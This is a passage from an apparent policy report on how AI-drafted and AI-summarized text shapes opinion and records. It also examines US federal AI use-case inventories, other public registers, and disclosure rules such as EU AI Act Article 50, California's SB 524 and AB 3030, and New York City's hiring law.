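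Participants generally did not work out what the extension had changed, and those without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. An unrequested feature had changed how people gathered information on a large scale, mostly without their noticing. The experiment measured clicks, so it cannot establish whether the feature also changed what people believed. Someone who clicks less may have missed an important qualification, or may have found a simple fact, such as opening hours, sooner.

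AI answers can also broaden what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzed an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, some of whom saw an AI answer above the search results on the newspaper's website. The answers spread readers' collective attention across more diverse news. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's own articles, so the result may not apply to web searches.

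### How small shifts could add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens when AI edits everyone's posts. Opinions in the model range from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions they read, all of which AI has altered.

Take invented numbers. Everyone starts at 0.5, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 1, so a post that should express 0.5 expresses 0.55. People give a weight of 0.2 to their original opinion and 0.8 to what they read. After one round, their opinion is

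0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54.

They now write posts from 0.54, which the AI moves up again. Opinions stop changing when they reach a value *x* that satisfies

*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1),

which gives *x* = about 0.64. The AI moved the first posts by only 0.05, but opinion ends up 0.14 higher.

The amplification depends heavily on how stubborn people are. If they give a weight of 0.8 to their original opinion and 0.2 to what they read, opinion settles at about 0.51, a smaller shift than the AI's first edit. The model therefore shows that small biases can grow as they pass between people, but not that they have done so on any real network. It also assumes that people never notice the slant and discount it. The autocomplete experiments support this assumption better than they support the rest of the argument.

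Unlike millions of separate human errors, a shared slant has a source that somebody can find and fix. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the published instructions for "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok. Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to a single guideline.

### Police reports, clinical notes and meeting summaries

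Software now drafts some police reports from body-camera audio and some doctors' notes from recorded consultations. It also summarizes meetings. In each case, it turns speech into a shorter written account that someone who was present is supposed to check.

The experiments on essays and shopping did not test documents like these. The nearest comparison is the 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews that Alessa and colleagues used, which are also records of people talking. Depending on the model, 22% to 26% of the summaries had a different tone from the interview, most often changing between negative and neutral, in either direction. In 4% to 6% of cases, the summary resembled the beginning of the interview noticeably more than the middle.

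Whether a change of tone is an error depends on the document. A calm summary of an angry meeting may be what its readers need, but in a police report a victim's fear may be part of the evidence, and in a clinical note a patient's distress may be a symptom. Giving too much weight to the beginning of a conversation could matter for all three documents, since people often mention an important symptom or settle a question just before they leave. One remedy Alessa and colleagues tried was to have the model summarize the beginning, middle and end separately and then combine the results.

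The person checking the draft may not catch such problems. Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which experts accepted a language model's suggestions with little revision. A low rate of editing is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them carefully. The amount of text people change is also a poor measure of safety. If a 300-word clinical note says that a patient "reports" chest pain when she denied having any, the doctor could rewrite half of the note for style without correcting that word.

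Finding out what happened requires three things: the recording, the AI's draft and the final document.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Recording and AI draft | What the software got wrong, left out or added |
| AI draft and final document | What the person kept and what they changed |
| Recording and final document | Which errors survived the check |

An organization that keeps only the final document can't make these comparisons. An audit log may show that AI drafted some of the text, but without the draft, nobody can tell whether an officer wrote a sentence or kept it from the draft.

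The omission matters most for police reports, because a court may later ask the officer to explain the wording. If suggested arguments can change a writer's opinion without the writer noticing, as in the autocomplete experiments, a suggested account of an arrest might also change what an officer remembers. The experiments did not test memories of events, so they give only a reason to investigate this. An officer who dictated a rough account before seeing the AI's draft would at least leave a record to compare it with. Naaman takes a similar precaution with his own writing, using AI only after he has written down his own thoughts.

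The English officer who asked Copilot to write a victim's statement had at least given it a transcript, so comparing the statement with the transcript could show what Copilot had added.

When AI drafts replies to patients, a recording may not exist or may not help. The doctor has to compare the draft with the patient's message and medical record, and the patient usually sees neither the draft nor the check. A fluent draft could also make the doctor less likely to check it. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed took good prose as a sign of expertise, and one began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. Doctors should be harder to mislead because they know far more about medicine than those writers knew about social media, but they also have less time per message.

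Errors in a meeting summary usually matter less, and several attendees can correct them, but only if they read the summary while they still remember the meeting. A month later, a colleague who wasn't there may treat the summary as the record of what everyone agreed, and those who were there may be relying on it too.

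## Inventories of AI use

Many organizations keep an inventory to track their use of AI. A police force, for example, can compare AI-drafted reports with the recordings only if someone there knows that officers use AI to draft them.

An inventory of AI use supports oversight only if four conditions hold. The items on it must be countable, and the people who compile it must find out about each use. Each entry must stay true after the supplier updates the product, and listing a use must lead someone to check it.

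The US federal government's inventory is a good test of these premises because it is large and public, and auditors and journalists have examined it for several years. In December 2020, the president ordered agencies to list their AI, and Congress made the requirement law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, writes the instructions for the inventory. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

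### What goes on the list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies have a lot of freedom in applying this definition. One could list an office assistant once for its whole staff, while another could list the same assistant separately for summarizing complaints and for drafting grant letters.

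OMB tells agencies to include AI embedded in other software, and to include a use if they are unsure. The law's definition of an "AI system" might suggest a narrower scope, because it leaves out common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors and map navigation.

A complete list of embedded AI would be very long. If each of a department's 50,000 employees used three AI features for two purposes each, listing every person's uses separately would take 300,000 lines. OMB concluded that it was "impracticable" to require separate reports on all AI in off-the-shelf products, but it also said that the law did not allow agencies to leave these uses out entirely.

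As a compromise, it lists twenty common uses that an agency may report collectively, once each, no matter how many offices have them. They include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, using AI tools in word processors, sorting incoming email, unlocking a phone with one's face and planning a route with a map application. The law gives word processors and map applications as its two examples of products that don't count, but the inventory now includes both in this shorter form.

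An agency must report each high-impact use individually, not on the collective list. In a memo to agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) calls AI high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services.

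### One agency's entire inventory

The US International Trade Commission (USITC) investigates, among other things, whether imports are harming American industries. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists of eleven rows from the collective list. Nine list Microsoft 365 Copilot, for purposes such as first drafts, summaries and computer code. The other two list Meltwater, for news, and a travel booking system. Every row gives "1-100" as the estimated number of licenses or users.

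The entry has some use. A company that has given the commission confidential sales figures can learn from it that some of the staff have Copilot, and can ask what those staff are allowed to put into it. The entry also puts the commission on record as saying it looked for other reportable AI and found none.

The inventory's nine rows don't show how many people use Copilot, whether the people with licenses use it at all, or whether the same people appear in every row. If the same 60 employees used it for all nine purposes, adding up the users in each row would give 540.

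The vague description of the purpose is the larger problem. "First drafts of documents" could mean a lunch invitation or a finding that imports have injured an industry. The form has no column for which documents AI drafts or whether anyone checks them, so an outsider could learn only that AI might have influenced a trade ruling, not whether it did.

Entries on the individual list have more fields, but agencies can fill them in just as vaguely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department had described the output of one FBI tool only as "text".

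### Growth of 70% or 105%

The difficulty of counting also affects the government's totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 3,611 individual uses for 2025, a 105% increase over 2024, including 445 high-impact ones. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%.

Both comparisons start from about the same total for 2025 but use different versions of the 2024 inventory. The earlier version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, one day after the deadline. The later version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025. The 376 additional uses all came from four agencies that had filed late: the departments of Education, Justice and Transportation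 and the National Credit Union Administration.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the count of December 17, 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| With the count of January 23, 2025 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The January count, leaving out NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| The January count, leaving out NASA and the Energy Department | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The 69% figure is fairer, because the 105% comes from counting four agencies' late reports as new AI use. The delay mattered even more for uses that affected people's rights or safety, which agencies had to mark in 2024. The December list had 227 of these and the January list had 351. All 124 additional uses came from the Justice Department. The December list was therefore missing more than a third of the uses that most needed oversight.

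Even the 69% increase partly reflects changes in what agencies reported rather than in how much AI they used. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it hadn't reported before. The year before, a clarification of what counts as research had lowered the totals of NASA and the Energy Department, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Leaving NASA out reduces the increase to 51%. The 40% in the last row, which also leaves out Energy, is probably too low because Energy's increase from 79 to 340 may be partly real.

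The count of 3,611 also includes AI that nobody was using. About 9% of the uses had been retired, because agencies must list a retired use once more before dropping it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were pilots or still in preparation.

The total counts only individual entries, so it misses most everyday use of embedded features. It excludes the Trade Commission's nine rows for Copilot, for example, although Government Executive counted 102 individual entries from agencies that used some version of the product. Government Executive reports that 56 agencies took part, while Brookings reports 41. Agencies that submitted only a collective list may explain some of that gap.

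The first premise holds fairly well for a system that an agency built or bought for one purpose, such as a program that reads medical scans. It hardly holds for an office assistant, as OMB more or less conceded when it introduced the collective list.

### Who knows what to list

The most thorough audit of what agencies report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), examined the inventories of 20 agencies, which had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five had given comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, such as a use listed without its stage of development, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its next inventory in response, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

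GAO compared what agencies had reported with the reporting instructions. This is a good way to find blank fields and wrong answers in existing entries, but it can't show how many uses agencies never entered. In its 2025 report, GAO considered the data reliable enough for "a general overview" of numbers and types of use.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which makes and guarantees loans to small companies, provides an example of a missing entry. It published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after the original order. In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticized the SBA for not reporting consistently.

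The SBA's inspector general then found that the new inventory left out a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans, although OMB's instructions cover pilots. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the software company Palantir in January.

Someone at the SBA knew about this program, since the agency had signed a contract for it that appeared in public records, but the information had not reached the list. This failure is much easier to fix than overlooking an embedded feature.

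Another small agency's collective form illustrates the harder problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which rules on disputes over workplace safety penalties, answered yes to five of the form's twenty uses and no to the other fifteen. It answered no to planning a route with an AI-driven map application, such as Google Maps, the form's own example, and to unlocking a phone by face.

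Someone at the commission has probably used Google Maps to get to a hearing. The commission may reasonably have read the question as covering only the products it supplies to staff, not what they do on their own phones. It also answered no to sorting incoming email with AI. The question's examples are SaneBox and OpenPaas, two specialized products, so someone whose ordinary email program filters spam might not think to count that filter.

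As in the surveys of firms, a form with examples should uncover more AI use than a general request to report any AI. But OMB does not require agencies to check the answers against software logs or a staff survey.

### Entries that go out of date

Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, and OMB encourages more frequent updates. But suppliers can change a product at any time, as the managers of Australian infrastructure complained.

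OMB's form for individual uses has fields for the supplier's name, the date the use began and a description of the output, but not for the model the product runs on or the date the supplier last changed the product. If an agency lists a tool that summarizes letters from the public, and the supplier later adds a function that recommends replies, the entry will describe the old product until somebody at the agency notices the change and corrects the entry.

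Vought addresses such changes mostly for high-impact AI. Agencies must monitor a high-impact use after deployment and reassess it after a "significant modification", meaning an update or new purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading. They may not review other uses again until the next annual inventory.

A collective entry has the opposite problem, because it contains so little that it stays true when the product changes. "M365 Copilot, 1-100" would remain true if Microsoft replaced the model, let Copilot read attachments or had it draft replies unprompted.

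Outsiders need a stable identification number to follow an AI use from one year to the next, and some agencies don't provide one. Brookings therefore matched entries by agency and name, which worked for a little over 1,000 uses. These included 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had marked in the 2024 inventory as affecting rights or safety, so Brookings could not trace about 40% of the 351 this way. Agencies may have renamed the others or left them out, and a reader can't tell which.

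The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, planned stricter controls. *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025) describes a team that reviews every request to use AI, and yearly re-registration of approved uses, which requires someone to recheck old entries. The plan specifically mentions generative features built into office software. In practice, however, GSA did not publish its inventory when other agencies did in early 2026, and the one it published later doesn't sort uses by risk.

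### When a drafting feature becomes high-impact

OMB's compromise depends on agencies noticing when an ordinary office feature has become high-impact. A gradual change could be very hard to notice.

Suppose an official decides whether people qualify for a disability benefit and asks Copilot to summarize each applicant's file. Summarizing long reports is one of the twenty collective uses. At first she reads the summary and then the file. The summaries are good, so after a few months she reads the file only in difficult cases, and by the end of the year she almost never reads it. Copilot's summaries have arguably become the principal basis for her decisions, so her agency ought to list this use individually and test it.

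The software hasn't changed, the agency hasn't bought anything, the supplier hasn't announced an update, and the log contains the same kinds of requests as before. The official is best placed to notice, but she would have to realize how much she now relies on the summaries and know that this matters under a memo she may never have read. Her supervisor sees the finished decisions, which may look the same.

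Vought's memo covers risks from AI even when the people making a decision do not know how much AI influenced it. But the memo leaves it to agencies to identify high-impact uses, and they can't easily do so if the people involved don't know how much AI influenced the decision.

Later investigators may not find much evidence of AI use either. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An AI summary may become a record if an official relies on it to make a decision. Even then, agencies may destroy some intermediate records once they have created the next record, so the summary could be gone by the time somebody asks about it.

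The phrase "principal basis" makes it harder to tell which uses count. In 2024 the test was whether AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. By that standard the disability summaries would count from the first day, and nobody would have to notice a change in how people use them.

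Whether AI was used in the decision-making process is an easier question to answer, but asking it would require agencies to report and test far more uses. An official who asks Copilot to shorten one paragraph of a decision letter could count as using AI in that process. The "principal basis" standard at least keeps attention on uses where a software mistake would probably become the government's.

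Agencies still have considerable discretion in applying the phrase. Vought lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use for such a purpose doesn't qualify. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that agencies exempted in this way. Counting them would raise the high-impact total from 445 to 555 and the share from 12.3% to 15.4%, not far below the 16.5% of uses that agencies marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024.

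Pre-employment screening is on Vought's list of presumed high-impact purposes. Yet in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that *supports* the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A score that helps a recruiter decide whom to interview could therefore count as high-impact or not, depending on how much she relies on it.

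The SBA's inspector general and its managers disagreed in the same way about the Palantir pilot. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, and the managers said it was not, although the software might flag loans as fraudulent. Detecting the fraudulent use of government services is also on Vought's list. An inspector looking for problems did notice this case, which involved a program with its own contract. Finding one official who had stopped reading files would have been much harder.

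### Whether listing leads to a check

Agencies don't have to do anything more for most of the uses they list. An agency that reports using AI for first drafts, for example, doesn't have to test the drafts. The required checks apply to high-impact uses and include testing before deployment, an assessment of the likely effects, an independent review, continued monitoring, training for the staff who use the system and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal.

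Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required risk management practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had moved four others back to preparation or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop.

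Other agencies reclassified uses they had listed as high-impact, which exempted those uses from the checks. In April, the Energy Department reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of them Copilot for Microsoft 365. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a system for managing records.

These decisions may have been correct. A general office assistant isn't usually the main basis for a decision or action, and an agency that labels too many uses as high-impact will waste effort on harmless ones. But the agency itself chooses the label that determines how much work it has to do, and an outsider can't judge that choice without knowing what Oak Ridge staff use Copilot for.

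On a broader measure, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked at least some of the required risk information. Brookings published this figure on April 15, so it may not reflect all the updates that agencies made around the deadline. A blank field also doesn't prove that nobody did the test. Friedler pointed out that Veterans Affairs might be taking as much care as before and publishing less about it. But when an agency doesn't report a test, the public can't tell whether it took place.

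### Registers in Britain and California

Registers elsewhere have also had trouble with completeness, even those meant to cover only important systems. The British government requires its departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. That month, the American inventory contained 351 uses that affected rights or safety. The comparison makes 33 look low, but it can't show how many British records were missing, because the two categories differ and the US government is much bigger.

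A 2023 California law requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. Its definition is broader than "principal basis" because it includes systems that merely assist a human decision. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had been asked and none had declared such a system. Yet California's prison system, it pointed out, uses software to estimate how likely people are to commit another crime.

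A register can therefore be incomplete even if it defines AI broadly, because someone at each body has to decide that the definition covers their software, and a body that reports having none may not be questioned further. The EU is also setting up a database of high-risk systems under its AI Act, but it is too new for anyone to judge how complete it is.

### What an incomplete list can still do

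Supporters of inventories can accept most of these criticisms. Brookings, which documented many of the gaps, recommends keeping the federal inventory and improving it with consistent identification numbers and fuller information about high-risk uses. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that this kind of documentation does a lot to build trust in the government's use of AI.

The best argument for AI inventories is that their value should not be judged by the share of all AI uses they list. Suppose an agency has ten AI systems that help decide who gets a benefit and 500 minor uses of AI in office software. An inventory that includes nine of the ten systems and 50 of the minor uses is less than 12% complete, but it covers 90% of the systems an inspector would most want to see.

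Systems of this kind are also the easiest to list because an agency normally buys or builds them for a stated purpose, so they have a contract, a budget and a person in charge. The changes at Veterans Affairs and the Labor Department suggest that a list combined with a deadline can lead agencies to withdraw AI that hasn't passed its checks. The SBA's inspector general could criticize the agency for leaving out the Palantir pilot only because the agency was required to list it.

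Even the collective lists are of some use as a rough measure of scale. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Congress could use a figure like that to decide whether staff need training, without knowing what individual employees typed.

The argument is weaker where an important decision depends on an ordinary tool. West Midlands Police could have kept a complete register of the systems it bought for policing and still had no entry for the Copilot output that put an invented football match into its case for a ban. An entry such as "Copilot: searching for information" would not have helped much. To find uses like this, an agency could start with its most important decisions instead of its software, and ask the people who make them what they read beforehand and where it came from.

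## Duties to disclose AI use

Asking officials what they read before making a decision works only if they know when AI wrote it. Many AI disclosure rules also depend on people knowing this, but the extent varies with who must disclose.

### Three duties

A supplier may have to label its software's output as AI-generated. An organization may have to tell people, such as patients or job applicants, when its use of AI affects them. An individual may have to tell an employer, an editor or a court that AI helped with a piece of work.

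All three duties could apply to one message. If a doctor uses an AI draft to answer a patient, the software company could mark the draft, the hospital could add a notice for the patient, and the doctor could record in the patient's file that she started from it.

Only the supplier is sure to know that AI produced the text, because its own software generated it. The hospital knows what it bought, but not necessarily which messages the software drafted, and the doctor knows that AI was used only if she noticed it. However, the supplier doesn't know what the text is for, so it can't decide whether a patient or a judge should be told.

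### What an individual duty presupposes

A rule that individuals must declare their AI use depends on them knowing about the use, judging that the rule covers it, and being willing to report it. Survey answers depend on the same three steps. For a declaration, the recipient must also be able to do something with it.

Suppose the office worker in Ohio has to declare any AI use in letters to clients. If she pastes a letter into ChatGPT, the main obstacle to disclosure is that she may not want to admit it. If Gmail finishes one of her sentences, she may not realize that she has used AI, and neither a threat of punishment nor a promise of leniency will make her declare something she didn't notice. If she does notice the suggestion, she still has to decide whether a four-word completion counts as AI use.

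Embedded features therefore mostly prevent the knowledge condition from being met, and then the judgment condition. Willingness is probably less of a problem, since few people would think worse of someone for keeping a suggested phrase like "see you on Thursday".

The last condition depends on what the declaration contains. A judge who learns that AI supplied the legal citations in a brief can look them up, but a client who reads that "AI tools may have assisted with this letter" doesn't know which sentences to check. The statement that appeared word for word in 95 submissions to a machine learning conference also didn't identify which parts to check.

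### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main disclosure duties on suppliers and organizations, which it calls "providers" and "deployers". A deployer is anyone who uses AI under their own authority for professional purposes. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* contains four duties.

| Who has the duty | When it applies | What they must do | Main exception |
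|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | People interact directly with its AI | Make sure they know it is AI | This is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Supplier | Its AI generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The AI only helps with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in |
| Organization | It uses AI to recognize emotions or to sort people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Uses that the law permits for detecting crime |
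| Organization | It publishes a deepfake, or AI text meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The other three duties have exceptions for law enforcement too. None of the four requires a worker to tell her employer anything.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force a few days earlier. In Article 50, it changed only the paragraph about codes of practice, but it also gave suppliers extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, that extra time ended on December 2, 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's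 worldwide turnover. There is little evidence on whether suppliers comply with the marking duty because it is so recent.

The amendment had a larger effect on a duty outside Article 50. Organizations that use high-risk AI to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Until then, the AI Act gives a job applicant in Berlin no right to learn that software scored her application, although data protection law may give her one.

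### Autocomplete and summaries

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list text and code completion, spam filters and automatic translation among the systems that do not interact directly with people. Under the guidelines, a supplier therefore doesn't have to tell users that a suggested sentence ending comes from AI. The law itself does not mention autocomplete, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

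It is less clear whether the supplier has to *mark* the suggestion. The European Commission exempts single words, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor polishing that doesn't change the substance or style. But standard editing doesn't include generating new content, and a suggested sentence ending that the writer hasn't yet thought of is arguably new.

In practice, most suggestions will carry no detectable mark because current methods often can't mark short text reliably. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which suppliers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, requires text to carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can find later. Because of this technical limit, the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

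A model's hidden word preferences are easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a supplier secretly divides the dictionary into two halves, and its model picks 75% of its words from one half. People who write without AI pick about 50% from each. In a text of 20 words, the model would use about 15 from the favored half. About one in 50 human texts of that length would have at least as many by chance, so a detector that flagged such texts would wrongly flag many writers. In a text of 200 words, the model would use about 150 from the favored half, which a person would almost never do by chance.

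Under the Code, the 24-word suggestions in the autocomplete experiments would need no watermark.

The exemption for short text covers only watermarks. When AI generates or alters the content of a Word document or PDF, the Code still requires a signed record of this in the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the text. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

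The European Commission says suppliers must mark AI summaries but not transcripts, because a transcript does not change the meaning of what was said. If the Ohio worker's video call had taken place in Dublin, only the summary would have needed a mark.

A colleague who receives that summary may still not know that AI wrote it, because the mark is for software to read. She would have to suspect it and then run a detection tool, which might not be available to her. For plain text, the European Commission lets suppliers restrict the tool to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead people.

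### Published text and human review

An organization has to disclose AI text only if it publishes the text to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The European Commission's example in the guidelines is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Private correspondence, a company's internal documents and a consultant's advice to a client don't count as published. The rule would not have required a label on the Birmingham police paper with the invented football match, even if Britain were still in the EU, because the police wrote it for a closed group.

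The newspaper can also leave out the label if a person has reviewed the summary and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. The European Commission interprets this exception to require that the reviewer know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking facts. Correcting the grammar or quickly approving the text is not enough. If AI rewrites part of an article after an editor approves it, the exception no longer applies.

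Such reviews will be difficult to verify. Organizations that follow the Code must have a policy on human review and name whoever is responsible, but the European Commission does not require them to document each review. An inspector could read a newspaper's policy and still not know whether anybody checked a particular article. A record of every editorial decision could expose journalists' sources, which is a good reason not to require one, but without such records the exception depends largely on trusting organizations to carry out the reviews.

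The organization's duty also depends on how its staff use AI. The European Commission treats employees who act under their employer's instructions and control as part of the deployer, so the newspaper, not the reporter, is responsible for the label. If a reporter uses a personal chatbot account without telling the editor, the newspaper may not know there is anything to label. It is also unclear who the deployer would be, because the newspaper never decided to use the chatbot.

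### Four cases

To compare the rules, suppose an employee of a company in Dublin does four things with AI in one day.

Grammar correction by a word processor counts as standard editing, so nobody has to mark or declare it. The exemption is based on the assumption that corrections don't change the meaning, which is usually true. But a one-word correction can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when the software changes "payment is now due" to "payment is not due".

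She then has an AI assistant draft a paragraph for the company's sustainability report. The assistant's supplier must mark the paragraph, at least in the file's metadata. If the company is publicly listed and publishes the report on its website for investors, it must label the text unless a qualified person has checked the substance and someone takes responsibility for it. If she puts the same paragraph in an internal memo, the company doesn't have to label it.

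The European Commission exempts AI text that a person has "properly reviewed and sent" from disclosure. For example, when a customer asks about a refund, an employee might send a reply suggested by her email program. If she properly reviewed it, the customer doesn't have to be told that AI wrote it. The supplier of an AI agent that sent the same reply by itself would have to make the agent disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review isn't enough, but the customer can't tell whether the employee read the reply carefully or only glanced at it.

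Finally, she reads an AI summary of a supplier's contract and decides not to renew the contract. The summary carried a mark, but her letter contains no AI text, so there is nothing in the letter to mark or label. Only she knows what the decision was based on, and Article 50 doesn't require her to tell anyone.

| Act | Must the supplier mark it? | Must the company tell anyone? | Could a reader detect it in the finished text? |
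|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sentence | No | No | No |
| Drafted paragraph | Yes | Only if it publishes the text on a matter of public interest without proper review | Possibly, if the mark survives |
| Accepted reply | Unclear, and usually too short for a watermark | No, if a person properly reviewed it | Hardly ever |
| Summary relied on but not quoted | Yes, the summary itself | No, unless the high-risk rules apply | No |

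The influence on a decision is probably greatest in the last case. An individual duty could cover it, but only if the duty applied to what she read, and most disclosure rules are about what people write.

### Police reports and patient messages

Since January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police reports to carry a notice if AI wrote all or part of them. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The police must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

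Keeping the AI draft is probably more useful than the notice, because a defense lawyer can use the draft to find out which sentences came from the software. If she reads only that AI wrote a report "fully or in part", she learns just that it might be worth asking questions.

The law works well for software that turns body-camera audio into a full report, but poorly for autocomplete, which finishes sentences while an officer types and so never produces a first draft to keep. An officer who takes a fact from an AI search summary and types it in her own words may not think that AI wrote any part of the report.

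California's AB 3030 has covered AI-written messages to patients since January 2025. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

Under the two laws, an officer who checks an AI-drafted report must still disclose the AI, but a doctor who checks an AI-drafted message need not. This difference is defensible because a court may need to know where an officer's wording came from, even if the officer agrees with it, whereas a patient mainly needs the advice to be right. Exempting reviewed messages also gives clinics a reason to have somebody read them. But a patient who receives an unlabeled message can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, checked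 an AI draft carefully, or approved the draft with barely a look.

### Journals and courts

Journals rely on authors to declare their own AI use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose AI-assisted technology they used to produce the work. The publisher Springer Nature sets a higher threshold for disclosure by exempting AI-assisted copy editing, which includes improving the readability, style and tone of human-written text.

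The word "tone" makes the exemption rather wide. If AI changes "the drug causes headaches" to "the drug may be associated with headaches", the claim is different, but an author could regard the new wording as a more suitable tone for a scientific paper. The change would go beyond standard editing under the EU's test, which is whether an edit affects meaning, style or intent.

Courts care most about invented citations and evidence. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. A lawyer who doesn't realize that her legal research software uses AI to write summaries could sign the first statement in good faith and be wrong. The second statement is safer because she can verify every citation in a brief without knowing which ones AI supplied.

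The Federal Court of Canada asks for a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content, but not when AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made herself. This distinction between AI as author and AI as adviser is sensible but hard to apply to a single sentence. For example, a lawyer might have to declare a suggestion if she pastes it in, but not if she retypes the same words.

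All these thresholds leave the decision to the person who has the duty to disclose. In the English case where an officer asked Copilot to write a victim's statement, the result was clearly more than copy editing, so any of these thresholds should have covered it. The thresholds differ mostly on smaller edits, where the user is also least likely to notice the AI.

### New York City's hiring law

AI use sometimes leaves traces in text, such as the telltale words in astronomy papers, but not in hiring decisions. A rejected applicant receives the same short, polite message whether a person or a program ranked her last.

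New York City has regulated automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using it.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, so the law covers employers that rely only on the tool's score, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the score a weight of 40% and experience and an interview 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, although the score may still determine who gets the job.

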